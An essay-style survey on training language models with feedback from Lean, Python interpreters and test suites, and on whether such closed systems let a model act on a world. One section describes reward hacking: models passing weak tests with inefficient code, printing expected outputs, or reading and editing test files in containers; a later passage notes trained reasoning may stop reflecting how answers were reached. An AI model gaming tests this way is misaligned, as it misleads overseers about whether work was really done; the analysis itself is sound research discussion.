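*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Nanyang Technological University and TikTok, gives a good example of a model changing its plan in response to an interpreter. The paper prints a trained model's solution to an AIME problem about a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. Opposite edges are equal in length, and the three pairs measure √41, √80 and √89. A point inside the tetrahedron is the same distance from all four faces, and the task is to find that distance.

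The model starts from the formula distance = 3V/S, where V is the volume and S is the total area of the faces. Its first program calculates the volume with SymPy, a Python library for exact algebra, and prints 160/3.

The model then plans to find S by adding the areas of the faces. Its second program calculates each area correctly, but SymPy prints the results as long products of nested square roots. The system cuts off the output at 512 characters, so the total never appears. The model writes that the expressions are too complicated and need simplifying. Its third program simplifies each area, enters the volume again as 160/3, and calculates the distance directly without printing S. The output is 20√21/63. A fourth program adds 20, 21 and 63, as the question requires, and gives the correct answer, 104.

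The areas in the second program were right, each equal to 6√21, and the interpreter did not reveal a mathematical mistake. The model changed its plan because of how SymPy writes square roots and the limit on output, neither of which follows from the geometry of a tetrahedron.

A model can also use a program's output to correct a wrong answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model has to work out which of 12 numbered balls a person took. It first answers 2, 10 and 13, although there is no ball 13. It then writes a program to check the answer. The program prints 3, 10 and 12, and the model changes its answer to match.

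### Training methods since ReTool and ToRL

Li and colleagues' method, ToRL, skips ReTool's first stage and starts reinforcement learning from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on examples of tool use. By default it allows only one program per answer, because graphics processors sit idle while the interpreter runs. The average training step took 118 seconds without programs, 237 seconds with up to one program per answer and 288 seconds with up to two. Allowing a second program raised average accuracy by about two percentage points. Li and colleagues also tried deducting 0.5 from the reward when code failed to run, but this didn't improve results, and they suspect it encouraged the model to write code that was too simple.

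With a limit of one program, the model can use the result in its reasoning but can't run another program in response. Even with a higher limit, it may run only one. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) reports that most successful solutions that used code ran it only once. In such cases the model receives a response to its action, but the exchange is much shorter than a typical search in Lean.

SimpleTIR allows five programs per answer at first and ten later in training. Xue and colleagues found that this made training unstable. Interpreter output often differs from the text a model learned from, and after reading it, the model tends to write increasingly improbable tokens, which can cause very large changes to the weights. A common sign of this problem is a "void turn", in which the model writes neither a complete program nor a final answer. SimpleTIR excludes from training any attempt that contains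 a void turn. A model with 7 billion weights scored 50.5% on AIME 2024 with this filter and 20.8% without it.

Xue and colleagues also stop the model as soon as it finishes a program and always insert the real output. Otherwise the model might write its own prediction of the output and reason from that.

R1-Code-Interpreter belongs to the same family of methods, and later work has varied the rewards and the tools. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards individual turns as well as final answers. On average, it did 3.0% better than GRPO in relative terms on five mathematical benchmarks. *ReVeal* (2025) trains a model on programming tasks to check its own solutions with tools. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) uses only a calculator. Its task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, so a model that is good at arithmetic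 could predict every response from the calculator.

### What survives between runs

These set-ups differ in how much of one run survives into the next.

A **fresh process** keeps the least between runs. The system starts Python, runs one program and closes Python, so the program's variables and functions disappear. The unit-test loop works this way, and many interpreters for mathematics appear to as well. SimpleTIR's prompt calls for "complete scripts, including necessary imports", which explains why the model had to enter the volume 160/3 again. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a program fails because it calls a function named `greedy` that it doesn't define. The error trace refers to a temporary file, which suggests that the system ran the program as a separate script. The model then writes a new program that includes the function.

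A **persistent session** keeps Python open between programs, as a computational notebook does. Variables and functions remain available, and so do mistakes. If a model sets n to 10 for a quick check and forgets to change it back, a later program that uses n will give the wrong result. The output then depends on the contents of the session's memory, m, as well as on the latest code:

(o_k, m_k) = I(c_k, m_{k−1}).

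A **container holding a repository** usually keeps the most changes from one step to the next. A container is an isolated environment with its own files, and a repository is the full collection of files for a software project. The model can edit source code, install or remove libraries, and start other programs. If it deletes a file, that file stays missing in later steps unless the model restores it. Wang and colleagues call this kind of work agentic coding and treat it as a separate problem from contest programming because it involves planning and interaction with an environment.

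| Set-up | What the model can change for later runs | When the changes disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh process | Only the conversation, through its own text and the output it causes | Variables and functions disappear after every run |
| Persistent session | Variables, functions, loaded libraries and the state of the random-number generator | When the session closes or crashes |
| Container with a repository | Files, installed software and running programs | When the trainer discards the container, usually after the task |

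The categories can overlap. A container may start a fresh Python process for every command, so variables are lost between commands but files remain. A sandbox that runs each program separately may leave files behind unless the trainer clears them.

In each set-up, the trainer normally restores the starting conditions before the next problem, and only the changes to the model's weights carry over. This requires isolating the model's code from the training system. Li and colleagues first tried a faster interpreter without this isolation, and found that certain errors in the model's code, such as illegal memory access, could crash the entire training run. They switched to a slower, isolated sandbox.

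### Clocks, random numbers and flaky tests

A short calculation run in a fresh process usually produces the same output every time. The tetrahedron program, for example, will always print 20√21/63 with the same version of SymPy. People often describe execution feedback as deterministic and free of noise, and Li and colleagues' equation o_k = I(c_k) likewise implies that the same code always produces the same output.

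Some programs, such as those that read the clock, give different results on different runs. A simulation that uses random numbers will also vary unless the programmer sets the seed, the number from which the random-number generator starts. Even a program with no deliberate randomness can vary. By default, Python changes how it arranges strings in a set each time it starts, so a program that prints such a set may list the items in a different order on each run.

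Resource limits can have the same effect, as they can in Lean. Gehring and colleagues' 10-second limit applies to real elapsed time, so a program that normally takes 9.5 seconds could pass one time and fail another. This matters more during training, when many programs may compete for the same processors. The default memory limit of one gigabyte is more predictable, though a program's memory use can also depend on the versions of Python and its libraries.

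Software developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Typical causes are a slow network, two parts of a program that finish in an unpredictable order, and an earlier test that leaves a file behind. Contest programs mostly avoid these problems because they only read an input and print an output. Repository tests are more likely to be flaky because they may depend on files, services and other programs.

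Small error rates can add up. If a suite contains 50 tests, and each independently fails a correct program once in every 1,000 runs, the chance that a correct program fails at least one test is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. If one of five correct responses to a problem scores 0 because of a flaky test, GRPO gives it a negative advantage and the others a positive one, so training makes a correct program less likely.

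### Tests that are repeatable but wrong

A test can give the same result every time and still be wrong. Another of Gehring and colleagues' examples asks for a series of sums over a list of up to 200,000 numbers. The model's second program calculates each sum from the beginning instead of building on the previous one, which takes about n³/3 steps for a list of n numbers. The longest permitted list would need about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ steps, or more than eight years at ten million steps a second. The program passed every public and private test, evidently because none of them used a list nearly that long, so the model received the full reward for a program that does not meet the requirements.

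Tests can also reject correct programs. If a problem asks for any two numbers that add up to 10, but the test accepts only 3 and 7, a program that prints 4 and 6 will fail. Running the test again won't reveal the mistake, because the result will be the same. To the model, the failure message looks like one caused by a real error, and the easiest way to get the reward is to satisfy the test instead of solving the problem.

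Some set-ups also give the model access to the tests. The messages in the unit-test loop include the expected outputs, so a model could write a program that just prints them. Gehring and colleagues keep the private tests separate partly to prevent this. In a container, the test files may be stored alongside the code the model is supposed to fix, so the model could read or even edit them. A model that learns to cheat this way may behave differently on other tasks too.

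## The case for and the case against

Lean, test suites and interpreters respond to a model while it is working on a problem. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to acting on a world, and much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "experience". Some use the word for any data an agent produces by trying things, while others reserve it for what an agent finds out about its surroundings. Sutton has used it both ways, so he appears on both sides.

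### Data that the agent makes itself

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero and AlphaProof, and his former teacher Sutton argue that AI can't get much further by learning from people. They say developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science, and that these data don't contain theorems nobody has yet proved. In their view, a fixed procedure for generating artificial data helps only until the model outgrows it. The data have to improve as the model does, and they think this happens when an agent learns from its own interaction with an environment.

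Silver and Sutton's first example is AlphaProof. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, then used reinforcement learning to generate a hundred million more by interacting with "a formal proving system". (Hubert and colleagues' figures differ because they count single proof steps and formal statements, not whole proofs.) Silver and Sutton credit this interaction with taking AlphaProof beyond what the existing formal proofs contained.

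Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of an action instead of from someone's opinion of it beforehand. A cake recipe, for example, would be judged by people who ate the cake, not by an expert who only read the recipe. They don't apply this distinction to Lean, but it helps their case. Lean accepts any valid proof, so a prover can earn a reward for an approach that its trainers, or even every mathematician, would have expected to fail.

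Their essay treats coding similarly. Language models first learned to use tools mostly from human examples, but later systems relied more on execution feedback, where "the agent actually runs code and observes what happens". The essay cites RLEF, Gehring and colleagues' unit-test loop, among other works. It describes such systems as a step towards agents that operate a computer through the same interface as a person.

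However, this argument is too broad to show that a model acts on a world. Right after AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton describe another success, this one in informal mathematics, in which the company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model on solutions the model wrote itself. Zhang and colleagues cite the same work as an example of a rule-based checker in single-step training. If an agent only has to produce its own data, then single-answer training also counts as experience, and it makes no difference whether Lean responds after every tactic or only at the end.

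### Proof steps and programs as actions

Zhang and colleagues' survey has a stricter test, based on its contrast between single-step and agentic training. Single-step training maximizes the expected reward for one response, E[r(a)], whereas agentic training maximizes the expected discounted sum

E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t)],

where R can include credit for progress along the way, such as passing some of the unit tests. By their definition of an action, `constructor` counts if the model sends it to Lean and waits for the new goals. If the model writes `constructor` in the middle of a whole proof, it is only text.

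The survey lists theorem proving and coding as applications of agentic training. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers commonly model formal proving as an MDP in which each tactic is an action. They call software engineering "an ideal testbed" because it is clear what a program does when it runs, and compilers, tests and execution traces supply feedback automatically. They sort the coding research into three levels: writing a program in one go, repairing it after feedback (as in RLEF), and working on a whole software project.

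Some provers in the survey even explore much as an agent explores an unfamiliar game. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 can search for a proof with an extra reward for reaching new tactic states. Silver and Sutton list this kind of curiosity among reinforcement learning's classic tools for discovering new behaviour.

The survey applies its definitions loosely. Zhang and colleagues describe agentic environments as changing under uncertainty, but they also say that proof assistants accept or reject proofs deterministically. This inconsistency is minor, because a certain outcome is a probability distribution with all its weight on one result. A more serious problem is that their chapter on mathematical agents includes RENT, a method that rewards a model for being confident in its own tokens, with no response from anything outside the model. A method's inclusion in that chapter is therefore weak evidence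 that it involves acting on anything.

The definitions still support a good argument that stepwise proving counts as acting on a world. Reinforcement learning has never required an environment to be physical or to have unknown rules, and chess and Atari games both qualify. In stepwise proving, the model's choices determine which goals it faces next, and it sees the result of each choice in time to use it. Ruling this out as acting on a world would also rule out AlphaZero's play.

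### Mathematics as planning

Sutton could readily accept that conclusion about AlphaZero. In the September 2025 interview, Patel pointed out that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said such a model seems to have the goal of getting problems right, and asked why the method couldn't be extended to other domains. "The math problems are different," Sutton replied. He agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, though he would not say that next-token prediction has a goal. But he saw finding a proof as closer to planning than to learning how the empirical world works.

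Later in the interview he divided an agent into four parts:

- The policy chooses what to do in a given situation.
- The value function estimates how well things are going.
- Perception builds the agent's sense of where it is now.
- The transition model predicts what will happen if the agent takes some action.

Sutton said that an agent learns the transition model from everything it observes after acting, and that reward is a small but crucial part of those observations. AlphaProof fits his division between the transition model and the rest of the agent, since its network learned a policy and a value function while Lean supplied the transitions.

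Sutton applied the same argument to Lean in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview with him and another of his former students. He said AI systems can handle games and mathematics because "we know the model". We know how the pieces move in a game and that Lean will take a proof from one state to the next. In his view, the field still lacks systems that learn a model and then plan with it.

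He said there were no instances of this, though he allowed that someone might find an odd counterexample. A well-known one is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned its own model of Atari games, chess, shogi and Go and planned with it. Silver and Sutton cite it in their essay. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent has discovered itself, which is easier to defend. Sutton and Javed also have a commercial interest here, since they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from experience.

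In the same interview, they object to artificial environments more generally. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. A simulated robot lacks the friction and wear of real motors, and engineers have to notice and correct each such error. Javed would rather agents learn from simulators they build from their own experience, because the agents could then correct the errors themselves.

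Only part of this objection applies to Lean. When the task is to write a proof that Lean accepts, Lean isn't simulating anything, so a model that learns how Lean behaves has learned how the real system behaves. A drone simulation, by contrast, can misrepresent how real drones behave. But Lean is a very small part of the world, and that part of the objection still applies.

### Non-interactive tasks and independent worlds

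Other researchers exclude mathematics for different reasons. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how to train language models as agents. The caption to their opening diagram contrasts this with earlier work on "non-interactive tasks such as math or code generation". Their introduction more carefully limits the contrast to static tasks "such as single-turn math problem solving" or coding. They say an agent has to make decisions in sequence, remember earlier turns and adapt to partly random feedback.

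Wang and colleagues' own test environments don't all meet this description. They include a one-turn bandit task with noisy rewards; Frozen Lake, where the model plans a route but its moves may not have the intended result; WebShop, where the model shops on a website; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Sokoban is deterministic. It is hard because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The `generalize` tactic can likewise make a goal in Lean unprovable. If Sokoban is an agent environment, then determinism can't be a reason to leave out stepwise proving, and their classification excludes only single-answer training.

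There is some evidence that acting over several turns is a different training problem. Standard single-turn methods often improved performance in these environments at first, but performance then collapsed as the model began repeating the same phrases and choices. In one set-up on Frozen Lake, keeping only the half of the starting situations where the model's results varied most prevented the collapse. But performance also collapsed on the bandit task, which has only one turn, and did not collapse on WebShop, which has several, so the number of turns can't be the whole explanation. Xue and colleagues found a different kind of instability when they let a model run several programs per problem, so in this respect an interpreter causes some of the same trouble as an agent environment.

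Asperti and colleagues deny that reinforcement learning gives a language model an external world, by which they mean one "evolving independently in response to actions". This phrase combines two requirements. The world must change even if the agent does nothing, as a city does, and it must also change because of what the agent does. Lean fails the first requirement because a tactic state stays the same until the next tactic is applied, but Sokoban and a chessboard during a player's turn fail it too.

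Asperti and colleagues' own account of proof assistants shows that stepwise proving meets the second requirement. Their denial is about language models in general, and their table of environments, which includes proof assistants, is about where rewards come from. So their review is good evidence that language-model training is usually described without an outside world, but it doesn't show that training in Lean must lack one.

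### Whether Sutton contradicts himself

Sutton's essay with Silver presents AlphaProof as an early success of learning from experience, yet in both interviews Sutton distinguishes mathematics from learning about the world. These statements are mostly consistent if we separate learning a skill by trial and error from learning facts about a world.

A chess beginner who has read the rules knows what every legal move does to the board but still plays badly. Playing a thousand games will improve the beginner's choice of moves without teaching anything new about how the pieces move. Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on its predecessor because it "did not use human knowledge but just went from experience". AlphaZero had the rules of chess from the start, so the experience he meant was practice, which AlphaProof had too.

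Silver and Sutton make the same distinction in the essay. They use AlphaProof, which proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, to illustrate how a system can learn to think from experience. They then warn that internal computation doesn't connect an agent to the external world. An agent that learned to reason from the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one from 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People had to run experiments to get from one way of thinking to the next.

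They also give two reasons for expecting an era of experience soon. One is that agents have begun to operate in complex real-world settings, for example by using a computer through its screen. The other is powerful reinforcement learning for reasoning, for which they cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek's model. On this reading, AlphaProof contributes a method of learning but not the contact with the world.

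The sources do conflict on whether a model can learn from experience without changing its weights. In a footnote to the essay, Silver and Sutton allow an agent to adapt "in-context", by using the feedback in its context. But when a Sequoia Capital interviewer mentioned in-context learning in 2026, Sutton answered that the models' weights never change. A general-purpose model that repairs a proof by reading Lean's error messages is learning from experience according to the footnote, but apparently not according to the interview.

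It is also unclear who "we" refers to in "we know the model". Researchers know Lean's rules, and a search program can run Lean to apply them. But the network that proposes `simp` cannot look up Mathlib's simplification rules. It may need some idea of what `simp` will do to a complicated goal, and it could get that only from training. So even if the search has a perfect transition model, the network may still have to learn something about how Lean behaves.

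### Acting by degrees

If a system can practise a skill without discovering how its environment works, then "acting on a world" combines features that can occur separately. The table below distinguishes two of them.

| | The agent knows, or can check beforehand, what an action does | The agent has to find out what an action does |
|---|---|---|
| **An action does not affect later situations** | Writing a complete answer to a mathematical problem | Setting each day's price at the ice-cream kiosk |
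| **An action changes what the agent faces next** | Playing chess, or proving a theorem in Lean tactic by tactic | Exploring an unfamiliar building |

Programming falls between the two lower boxes. Python's rules are public, but in an example from Gehring and colleagues, the model learned about the time limit only when its program exceeded it.

A middle view is that these settings involve acting on a world to some degree. Zhang and colleagues' three levels of coding research suggest a scale, from a single program through repair to a whole software project. Silver and Sutton describe a longer one, from conversation, through running code and operating a computer, to controlling a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory. Any single scale is weakened by the fact that the features don't always increase together. The kiosk owner has more to discover than a chess player, but the chess player's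 actions have more effect on what happens next, so neither is simply acting more than the other.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an online post from late 2024, argues against using reinforcement learning to make general models more capable. In the discussion that followed, the writer ranked training on real-world tasks as far more dangerous than training on hard mathematical problems, and mathematical training as more dangerous than plain text prediction.

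Mathematics ranks above text prediction here for three reasons, all of which apply even when the model is trained to give a single answer and nothing responds to it. A reward for solving hard problems encourages a model to plan ahead. Because the reward depends on the final result, the model's written reasoning no longer has to reflect how it reached the answer. And if a model learns to solve problems instead of imitating people, there is no reason to expect its ability to stop at human level.

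One commenter argued that the usual worries about agents did not fully apply to models trained on mathematics, because companies were training them to reach correct answers and not "to accomplish things-in-the-world". But the commenter also thought that anyone could remove this difference after training by prompting a capable model to keep pursuing a goal with whatever tools it had. Another commenter agreed that reinforcement learning makes a given model riskier, but saw no theoretical reason for this except that reinforcement learning works. If two systems were equally capable, this commenter preferred one that combined a weaker text generator with trained, readable reasoning to one with a stronger text generator that reasoned internally.

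These are arguments without experiments, and the ranking has no separate level for Lean or a test suite. The categories have also become harder to distinguish. The writer worried that training on real-world tasks would soon become common, and Zhang and colleagues already describe reinforcement learning on websites and real Android devices. They also report that the developers of Qwen3-Coder, a coding model, trained it in 20,000 software environments running in parallel.

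Speed further complicates the ranking, because a model may learn less about the world from a closed environment but build up its skills there much faster. Silver and Sutton agree that agents acting in the world for long periods bring greater risks, since people have fewer chances to step in. But they add that physical experience, such as a drug trial, takes time, which may slow AI's self-improvement. Lean imposes no comparable delay, and AlphaProof could generate a hundred million proofs.

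### The points in dispute

The two sides part on four points:

- They disagree about whether a model can learn anything by acting on a system with fixed rules that it could not, in principle, have worked out from the rules alone.
- They disagree about whether an action has real consequences if a trainer can undo it or erase its effects when the task ends.
- They disagree about whether the responses teach a model how its environment behaves or only which of its own habits earn rewards.
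- They disagree about whether a model that has learned to act on proof checkers and interpreters will also act more capably in environments that nobody has fully specified.

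## What a system with fixed rules can teach an agent that acts on it

Lean and Python may be called "closed" because they follow fixed rules, but the word can mean several things. What new things a model can learn by acting on them, if any, depends on which meaning applies.

### Three meanings of "closed"

A system can be closed in any of these senses:

- It is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect.
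- It is known, so the agent has the rules before it starts.
- It is isolated, so nothing outside the system interferes while the agent acts on it.

Courses on AI usually teach these as separate properties. *Tasks & Agent Types* (Blair, 2018), a set of university lecture slides, defines "deterministic" and "known" separately. It also defines "static" environments as those that don't change while the agent is deliberating, which is close to being isolated. Whether an environment is known depends on the agent, since the same game is known only to players who have read its rules.

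| System | Deterministic? | Known? | Isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Yes, apart from limits on running time | The rules are public, but a network can't work through all of them | Yes |
| Test runs | Usually, for short programs in a fresh process | Python's rules are public, but the private tests are hidden | Yes in a sealed sandbox, no if the program uses a network |
| Go | Yes for the board, though an opponent's reply can vary | Yes | No, because an opponent moves between turns |
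| Atari games in the original emulator | Yes, in almost all games | No, the agent usually sees only the screen | Yes |

No two rows of the table are the same. Go's rules are the most completely known, but another player keeps changing the board. Enemies in an Atari game move even if the player does nothing, but the emulator calculates their moves from the current state of the game, so they are not an outside influence.

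To keep Lean deterministic, its protection against runaway tactics counts heartbeats instead of seconds, which Lean's documentation calls a "deterministic timeout." In a forum thread that Dorais (2021) started, Mario Carneiro explained that heartbeats are a more deterministic substitute for time. He believed they roughly count how often Lean allocates memory for new expressions.

It is harder to say whether Lean is a known environment. A chess player can list every legal move before choosing one, but a prover discovers many of its legal moves by trying them. The theorem-proving paper *Bourbaki* (2025) notes that only a limited number of actions are valid in any Lean state, but it does not assume that the prover knows beforehand which ones they are. The prover in *NanoProof* (2026), like AlphaProof, finds out by running each tactic in Lean. In *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search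 in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), an invalid tactic leads to a failure state from which there is no return. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) concludes that the agent has to learn which actions are feasible.

### Memorizing Atari games

Go, like Sokoban, is deterministic, so determinism alone can't disqualify Lean as an environment. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games that researchers have used to test agents since 2013, is also deterministic. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the original console had no source of randomness. The emulator started each game in the same state, and a given sequence of actions always led to the same outcome.

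Machado and colleagues did think this was a problem, though, because an agent could get a high score by memorizing a good sequence of actions and repeating it without looking at the screen. Engineers call this open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the agent chooses each action in response to what it observes.

To show how far memorizing can go, Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of all the histories it has visited, where a history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once after a given history is enough to learn its result. The Brute works backwards through the tree to find the best sequence it has found, then replays it, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better sequence. In an earlier test, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

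The remedy was "sticky actions", in which the emulator has a 0.25 probability at each time step of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. The agent can still react, since it can send another action at the next step, but a memorized sequence soon stops matching the game. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training for the Brute and for DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen.

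| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute outscored DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders when the games were deterministic. With sticky actions, The Brute's scores fell by about 96% and 90%, while DQN's hardly changed. So an agent trained in a deterministic environment can learn to react to what it sees, as DQN did, but its score there doesn't prove that it has learned to.

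Like the Brute, AlphaProof's search builds a tree of what it has tried and needs only one run to find out what an action does. But a proof is a fixed sequence of actions that people want to work every time they run it, so finding one that always works is a success, not a loophole. Whole-proof generation is open-loop control, and it works because Lean adds no randomness.

A network trained in Lean would have the equivalent of the Brute's weakness if it had memorized proofs of its training theorems and couldn't prove any others. Researchers can detect this by testing it on theorems it has never attempted. In Atari, varying the starting position was a less effective test for memorization. According to Machado and colleagues, methods like the Brute still perform well when each game begins from one of a set of possible starting states, because everything after the start remains deterministic.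 If a learner meets the same starting states again, it can memorize a good sequence of actions for each one.

Sticky actions would make little sense in Lean, because the finished proof only has to work when Lean runs the tactics as written. But a model trained without random disturbances may be worse at handling them elsewhere. Machado and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison in which an Atari agent trained with some randomness did worse in the deterministic games than an agent that memorized, but coped better with several kinds of mild disturbance.

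### Uncertainty about logical facts

Lean's output follows from its rules, its library and the theorem. A reasoner with unlimited time could work out the result of every tactic from these, so it would learn nothing about what tactics do by running them. This is the strongest reason for treating mathematics as planning, as Sutton does, but it applies only to a reasoner with unlimited time. A reasoner with limited time can be uncertain about things that already follow from what it knows.

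*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a computer whose program we know but whose output we can't predict. The output might depend on a coin toss we didn't see, or the program might calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which we haven't worked out ourselves. We could work out the digit by thought alone, but not the coin toss. Until we do the calculation, though, we would bet at even odds in either case, and seeing the output would teach us something.

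Ordinary probability theory can't describe uncertainty about the digit. Under its rules, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If φ is true, it is a logical truth, and every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect probabilistic reasoner therefore has to be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. It can't give φ a probability of 10%, even though this is the sensible estimate for anyone who hasn't calculated the digit.

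Garrabrant and colleagues replace this rule with a requirement that a limited reasoner can meet, which they explain using a stock market. A share in each statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits from it.

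Suppose a share in the claim "the nth digit of π is a 7" pays $1 if the claim is true, and a reasoner always prices these shares at 50 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who kept selling the shares to the reasoner would earn an average of about 40 cents on each. If there is no efficient way to predict the digits, the reasoner must move its price towards 10 cents to avoid being exploited indefinitely. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can avoid such exploitation. As the program slowly receives proved theorems, it learns to predict many kinds of theorem long before their proofs arrive. They call the program impractical because it uses its resources inefficiently and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run.

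For a network choosing a tactic, whether `simp` will close a complicated goal is like the question about the digit. The answer is already determined, but the network can't carry out all the steps `simp` would take, so it has to estimate. Running `simp` gives the answer, and many runs can teach the network which kinds of goal `simp` usually closes. The time limit and the version of Mathlib are more like the coin toss, since the network can't deduce them from the mathematics.

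This answers the claim that fixed rules leave nothing to learn, but two qualifications favour Sutton's side. First, as a model gets better at working out what `simp` will do, it has less to learn from running it. The owner of an ice-cream kiosk can't replace experience with thought, because reasoning alone won't reveal how customers will react to a new price. Second, the program that Garrabrant and colleagues describe doesn't act or choose which theorems it receives, and they state that it is not a decision-making algorithm. Their result shows that a limited reasoner can learn from logical facts, but not whether it has to obtain them by acting or could just read them.

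### Why records of proofs can teach what a step does

In one respect, reading is as good as acting. Suppose the next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a, so that s′ = f(s, a). In a record of other people's proofs, every time someone applied a in s, the result was f(s, a). If the model applies a in s itself, the result is again f(s, a), because choosing the action changes who picks it but not what it does. In Pearl's notation,

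P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, do(a)).

To see when this can fail, let u be anything hidden that already existed before the action, such as the weather at the kiosk. Then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_u P(s′ | s, a, u) P(u | s, a),
P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ_u P(s′ | s, a, u) P(u | s).

The two lines differ only in the last factor. Someone else's choice of a may be evidence about u if that person knew u, but one's own choice of a is not. If s and a fix the next state, however, P(s′ | s, a, u) is the same for every u, so we can move it outside the sum. The remaining probabilities add up to 1 in both lines, so the results are equal.

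The equality doesn't require determinism. It also holds in a board game with dice, as long as the players can't predict the rolls, because the choice of a move then carries no information about the roll. Ortega and colleagues similarly point out that once the model can see which of their two boxes holds the prize, it makes the same prediction whether it treats the opening of a box as an observation or as an intervention. In a deterministic system, a single example is also enough to learn what an action does in a given state.

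A record that includes the tactic states can therefore teach a model what `constructor` does to the goal q ∧ p as well as trying it would. But an ordinary Lean file contains only the theorem and the tactics. Lean displays the goals when someone runs the file, and the author usually saw them while writing. A model that reads only the file has to work out the goals itself, and if it can't, they are effectively hidden from it.

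An invented example shows how much a hidden goal can matter. Half of all goals are arithmetic. A certain tactic works on 90% of arithmetic goals and on 10% of the others. Experts know this, so they use it on 90% of arithmetic goals and on 10% of the others, choosing only by the kind of goal. Out of 1,000 goals:

| Kind of goal | Number of goals | Experts use the tactic on | It works for them on | It would work, if tried on every goal, on |
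|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 500 | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Other | 500 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 410 | 500 |

In a record of only the tactics and their results, this tactic worked 410 times out of 500, or 82%. A model that used it on every goal would succeed only 50% of the time. The record is misleading because experts mostly used the tactic where it was likely to work.

If the record also shows the kind of goal, the gap disappears. Experts succeeded on 405 of 450 arithmetic goals, or 90%, and the model would succeed on 450 of 500, also 90%. For the other goals, both figures are 10%. If the record showed each goal in full, a reader with enough time could predict the result exactly, because Lean is deterministic. The percentages only describe how results vary between goals.

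By this argument, a tactic-by-tactic prover can learn what individual steps do without acting, if it has records of enough steps and the states in which people took them. This weakens the claim that stepwise training in Lean provides a kind of causal knowledge that a model can't get from passive data.

### What acting still adds

Records of proofs leave things out, most obviously failures. The record in the example included the 90 times the tactic failed for experts, as a log of everything they typed might, but a published proof contains only the steps that worked. Someone who read only published proofs would see the tactic succeed 405 times out of 405 on arithmetic goals and 5 times out of 5 on the others. Knowing the kind of goal would no longer help, because the reader would estimate a 100% success rate for both kinds, when the correct rates are 90% and 10%.

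This doesn't contradict the derivation, which applies only to combinations of state and action that appear in the record. Published proofs leave out the combinations that fail. A prover that acts produces many failures of its own, and although another prover's log could also supply them, acting is the easiest way to get them. Whether the model learns from the failures depends on the training method, and AlphaProof's network never received them.

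Records of experts' proofs also leave out the states that experts don't reach. A model that chooses a strange tactic may reach goals that no expert has ever had to prove, and its mistakes can then compound. Lean responds to tactics in those states as it does in any other, so a model that acts can gather data about the states its own tactics lead to.

Finally, the equality covers only the next state, not the success of the whole proof. Experts who apply a tactic usually have a plan for what to do next. In the record, a certain way of splitting a goal may nearly always lead to a finished proof, but perhaps only for people who know how to prove the two halves. A model without the plan can get the same two goals and then fail. To learn its own chance of finishing from a given state, it has to make attempts and see how they end. AlphaProof's value estimates serve a similar purpose.

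### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

If a record shows an intervention, it seems to matter little who carried it out. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, tested this with three variables that switch on and off. In one version, the first variable triggers the second, which triggers the third. In the other, the first triggers both of the others, but the third responds after a longer delay. Lansdell chose settings that make the two versions look the same to someone who only watches. A small network received ten observations and was rewarded for correctly identifying which version had produced them.

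Watching the undisturbed system didn't give the network enough information to tell the versions apart. The network learned to solve the problem after a few thousand trials when something outside switched variables on at random and it could see which ones, and also when it switched the variables itself. Watching interventions was therefore enough for this task, although the network still learned to interpret them through reinforcement learning.

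Lampinen and colleagues went further and used no reinforcement learning. They asked whether an agent could learn how to experiment just by imitating records of someone else's experiments. Each episode used a new system of five variables, A to E, with randomly chosen causal links between them. The agent first had five steps, enough to change each variable once and see the results. It was then told to make a particular variable as large as possible.

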